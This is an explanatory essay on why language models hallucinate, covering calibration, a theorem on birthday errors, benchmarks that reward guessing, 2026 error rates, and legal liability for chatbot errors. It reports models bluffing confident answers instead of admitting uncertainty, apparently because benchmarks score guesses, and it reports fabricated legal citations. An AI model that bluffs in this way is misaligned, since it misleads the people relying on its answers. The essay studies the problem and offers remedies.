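The British politician John Prescott was born in Prestatyn, Wales, on May 31, 1938. When Sobieszek and Price had GPT-3 write about him, it gave his birthplace as Hull and got the year slightly wrong. Prescott studied in Hull and later represented it in Parliament, so the two names often appear together. GPT-3 had apparently learned that a biography names a town at this point and that the town should be connected to Prescott.

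Errors like this are hard to spot. In 1981, the psychologists Erickson and Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. More than half answered "two", although most of them knew the story is about Noah. People often miss a wrong detail if it is closely related to the right one, an effect known as the Moses illusion. Sobieszek and Price point out that GPT-3 makes this kind of substitution.

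Sobieszek and Price draw on research suggesting that people guard against false information by checking it against what they already believe and considering its source. The false claim that Prescott was born in Hull, rather than Prestatyn, fits what most readers know about him. If a journalist publishes it under her own name, readers will judge it by her reputation and won't know that a model wrote it. Sobieszek and Price also expected later models to train on such articles and pick up the errors, which is a more specific version of Floridi and Chiriatti's worry about cheaply produced text.

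The experiment with the question about Moses shows how a plausible error can get past readers. Psychologists wrote the question, so the experiment doesn't measure how often readers miss a model's errors. It does suggest that careful reading is a weak safeguard, because most of the people who missed the error knew enough to correct it.

### Calibration and signals of truth

If Sobieszek and Price are right, a model trained only on text shouldn't be able to separate true statements from plausible ones. One way to test this is to check the model's calibration. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability are correct. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's results showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning,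 so its probabilities contained information about which answers were correct.

The format may explain this, because exam questions in training text usually come with correct answers. A prompt that looks like an exam may therefore indicate that the answer should be true of the actual world, even without the word "truthfully". The model might still be tracking what appears in answer keys instead of what is true, but these are usually the same.

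GPT-4 was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning, so training that makes answers more useful can also make the model's confidence a worse guide to their accuracy. Kalai and colleagues cite other signals of accuracy. A model's internal activity and its responses when asked how certain it is both help predict whether its answers are accurate. Inconsistent answers to related questions can also reveal errors. If a model gives Prescott's birthplace as Hull in one run and Manchester in the next, it is probably guessing.

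These signals don't prove that a model represents truth, since it might only be tracking what careful raters would accept. For someone deciding whether to rely on an answer, that difference matters only where careful raters are wrong.

Training for accuracy helps more than prompting, because a reward can favor answers that are true of the actual world even if no prompt can restrict the model to them. Kalai and colleagues report that several kinds of fine-tuning reduce hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Sobieszek and Price expected the modal limit to persist in later language models. The limit explains GPT-3's mistakes well, but it predicts the behavior of models trained on more than text prediction less well. Their point about birthplaces holds up better, because no amount of training helps with a fact the model has never encountered.

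### Why models make up birthdays

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. They explain such errors by comparing writing with an easier task, which is to say whether a given statement is valid. Half the statements in this task come from the training text, which they assume contains no errors, and the other half are random errors. A language model can do the task by accepting any statement to which it gives a high enough probability. They prove that

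error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when judging) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid responses to wrong ones, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. A question about a birthday has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.005. If a model misjudges 10% of such responses and δ is 0.01, the error rate of the responses it writes will be at least 2 × 0.10 − 0.005 − 0.01, or 18.5%.

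Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only learn them from its training text. If 20% of the birthday facts in that text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Their estimate uses an idea of Turing's for working out how much is missing from a sample. If many birthdays appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all, and a model that guesses these will almost always be wrong. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears so often in the training text.

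The model could write "I don't know" instead, but training on text prediction discourages this. Obituaries give dates of birth and rarely mention that the writer doesn't know them. A base model that declined to answer much more often than its training text does would be badly calibrated, which would make δ large. The theorem therefore shows that a base model that matches its training text closely will make errors even if the text contains none. Other language models can avoid such errors. Kalai and colleagues describe one that never hallucinates because it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for sums, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

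*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) notes that errors are inevitable in a weaker sense, because a model that gives every possible text some probability will sometimes write something false. That could mean only one false answer in a trillion, so it has little bearing on whether to trust a model.

### Must an ungrounded model hallucinate?

Floridi and colleagues say that hallucinations "cannot be technically eradicated". They argue that a model without grounding has no independent way to distinguish a plausible claim from a true one, so nothing prevents it from writing that the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin. But by their own definition, a model that refused every question would never hallucinate, even without grounding. To show that hallucination is inevitable, they need a further premise, perhaps that a useful model must answer a wide range of questions and can't reliably identify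 which to refuse.

People can reasonably expect a useful model to answer a wide range of questions. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to cover the full range of valid text. Some errors may therefore be unavoidable in a model that answers such a wide range. This trade-off doesn't depend on grounding, and Kalai and colleagues' own theorem doesn't involve grounding either. A robot with cameras that had read the same obituaries would be no more likely to know a birthday that was missing from them.

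The claim that models can't tell which questions to refuse has even less to do with grounding. To avoid a hallucination in Floridi and colleagues' sense, a system has to compare its answer with human sources, which are usually texts. It can find that no encyclopedia puts the Eiffel Tower in Berlin even if it has never seen the tower. Floridi and colleagues discuss such a system, OracleAgent, and write that it ensures soundness by taking its answers from a human knowledge base or verifying them against it. OracleAgent supports their point that models depend on human knowledge, but it also suggests that an ungrounded model can avoid hallucinating where it has good sources to consult.

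### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame the persistence of hallucinations partly on how researchers test models. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth might give partial credit. If a model has a 10% chance of guessing a birthday correctly, guessing scores 0.1 points on average, while saying "I don't know" scores nothing. Developers who want to do well on these tests therefore have a reason to train models that guess.

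They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 60% sure should then decline, because answering would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6 points on average. If it is 80% sure, it should answer, because it would score 0.2 points on average.

This explanation doesn't depend on whether models understand anything. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff in exams, and a student can bluff on one question while understanding the rest of the subject.

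### Current error rates

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026) explains that the benchmark's hallucination rate covers only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. It is the share of these that the model answers wrongly instead of admitting that it doesn't know. A rate of 86% therefore doesn't mean that a model is wrong on 86% of all questions.

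Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. Voss presents the figure as a share of all factual questions, but it probably follows the benchmark's usual definition. To make the rates easier to interpret, the last column of the table converts each one into the share of a model's answers that would be wrong, assuming the model got half of all the questions right.

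| Model | Date | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers among those given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | June 2026 | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | June 2026 | 86% | 46% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 48% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | 36% | 26% |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 28% | 22% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | 4.2% | 4% |

The June and November figures aren't strictly comparable, because Artificial Analysis (2026) removed benchmark questions that were public or had become too easy in October and added new ones. The questions are meant to be hard, so error rates in everyday use should be lower. Even so, the gap between 94% and 4.2% is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models inevitably bluff. Voss gives rates of 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7% for GPT-5.4 on summarizing tests, as of July 2026.

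A model can get more facts right without becoming less likely to make up an answer when it lacks the correct one. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in factual accuracy in November, but that ranking doesn't show how either model behaves in that situation.

The company's overall index now gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5%. If the second score is 100% minus the hallucination rate, then for a model that gets half the questions right and seldom guesses, a guess raises the expected score only when it is more likely right than wrong. Kalai and colleagues' proposal has a similar effect when its threshold is 50%.

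### Checking instead of understanding

A reader who can check an answer needs less reason to trust whatever produced it. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and a check catches 90% of the errors while passing every right answer. The reader then accepts 955 answers, 5 of them wrong, so the error rate falls from 5% to about 0.5%. The table compares this with other cases.

| Model's error rate | Check | Errors among accepted answers |
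| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | None | 5% |
| 5% | Catches 90% of errors | 0.5% |
| 5% | Catches 90% of errors but rejects 20% of right answers | 0.7% |
| 5% | Catches half of errors | 2.6% |
| 40% | Catches 90% of errors | 6.3% |

A careful reader who is subject to the Moses illusion may catch closer to half the errors than 90%. A second check that also catches 90% would reduce the 0.5% to about 0.05%, but only if the two checks tend to miss different errors. A second model trained on much the same text may rate Hull as just as plausible when it reviews the Prescott biography.

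Mathematics has an unusually good way to check a model's answers. The AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, for example, come with versions for the proof checker Lean. Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from its axioms and earlier results, so it rejects a step that depends on a wrong sign. The check doesn't require the author to understand the proof, and Lean doesn't understand it either. Someone who understands the problem still has to confirm that the formal statement matches it, but that is usually much less work than checking a long argument. Without a formal version, mathematicians have to read the whole proof themselves.

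Most subjects have nothing like Lean. A lawyer can look up whether a case exists, but has to read it to find out whether it supports the argument. Many don't even check that it exists. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had counted 1,598 US court cases involving citations invented by AI, up from about 200 a year earlier. In one of them, two attorneys had to pay more than $110,000 for filings that contained 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. When a model gives sources, those need checking too. Voss also describes a study of AI platforms in which the three lowest-ranked got their cited sources wrong more often than their answers.

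The argument that we shouldn't rely on a model because it doesn't understand is most convincing when an answer can't be checked in time, or at all. A patient deciding whether to have surgery can't try both options, and historians may never settle what caused a war. In such cases, people usually choose an adviser who has a good record on similar questions and can explain the reasons for a recommendation. If a model has neither a record on such questions nor an understanding of them, they have little reason to rely on it.

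### Who answers for a wrong answer

Someone other than the user can also be responsible for checking a model's answers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that passengers could claim the reduction after buying a ticket. Its reply linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow claims for trips already taken. Moffatt bought tickets and flew, and the airline then refused to pay the reduction.

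Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot. The tribunal saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

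The tribunal didn't need to decide whether the chatbot understood refunds. Moffatt had good reason to rely on its answer because Air Canada had put the chatbot on its website and, unlike the chatbot, could be held accountable for what customers were told. According to Voss, the Regional Court of Munich reached a similar conclusion in May 2026, when it held Google directly liable for harmful false claims in its AI Overviews. The court treated the claims as the company's "own statement" and not as search results.

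Floridi and colleagues place all responsibility with people, and these cases suggest how to divide it. The attorneys, who were users, were fined because checking citations is part of their job. Moffatt was also a user, but Air Canada wrote the refund policy and could have tested the chatbot's answers against it before any passenger read them.
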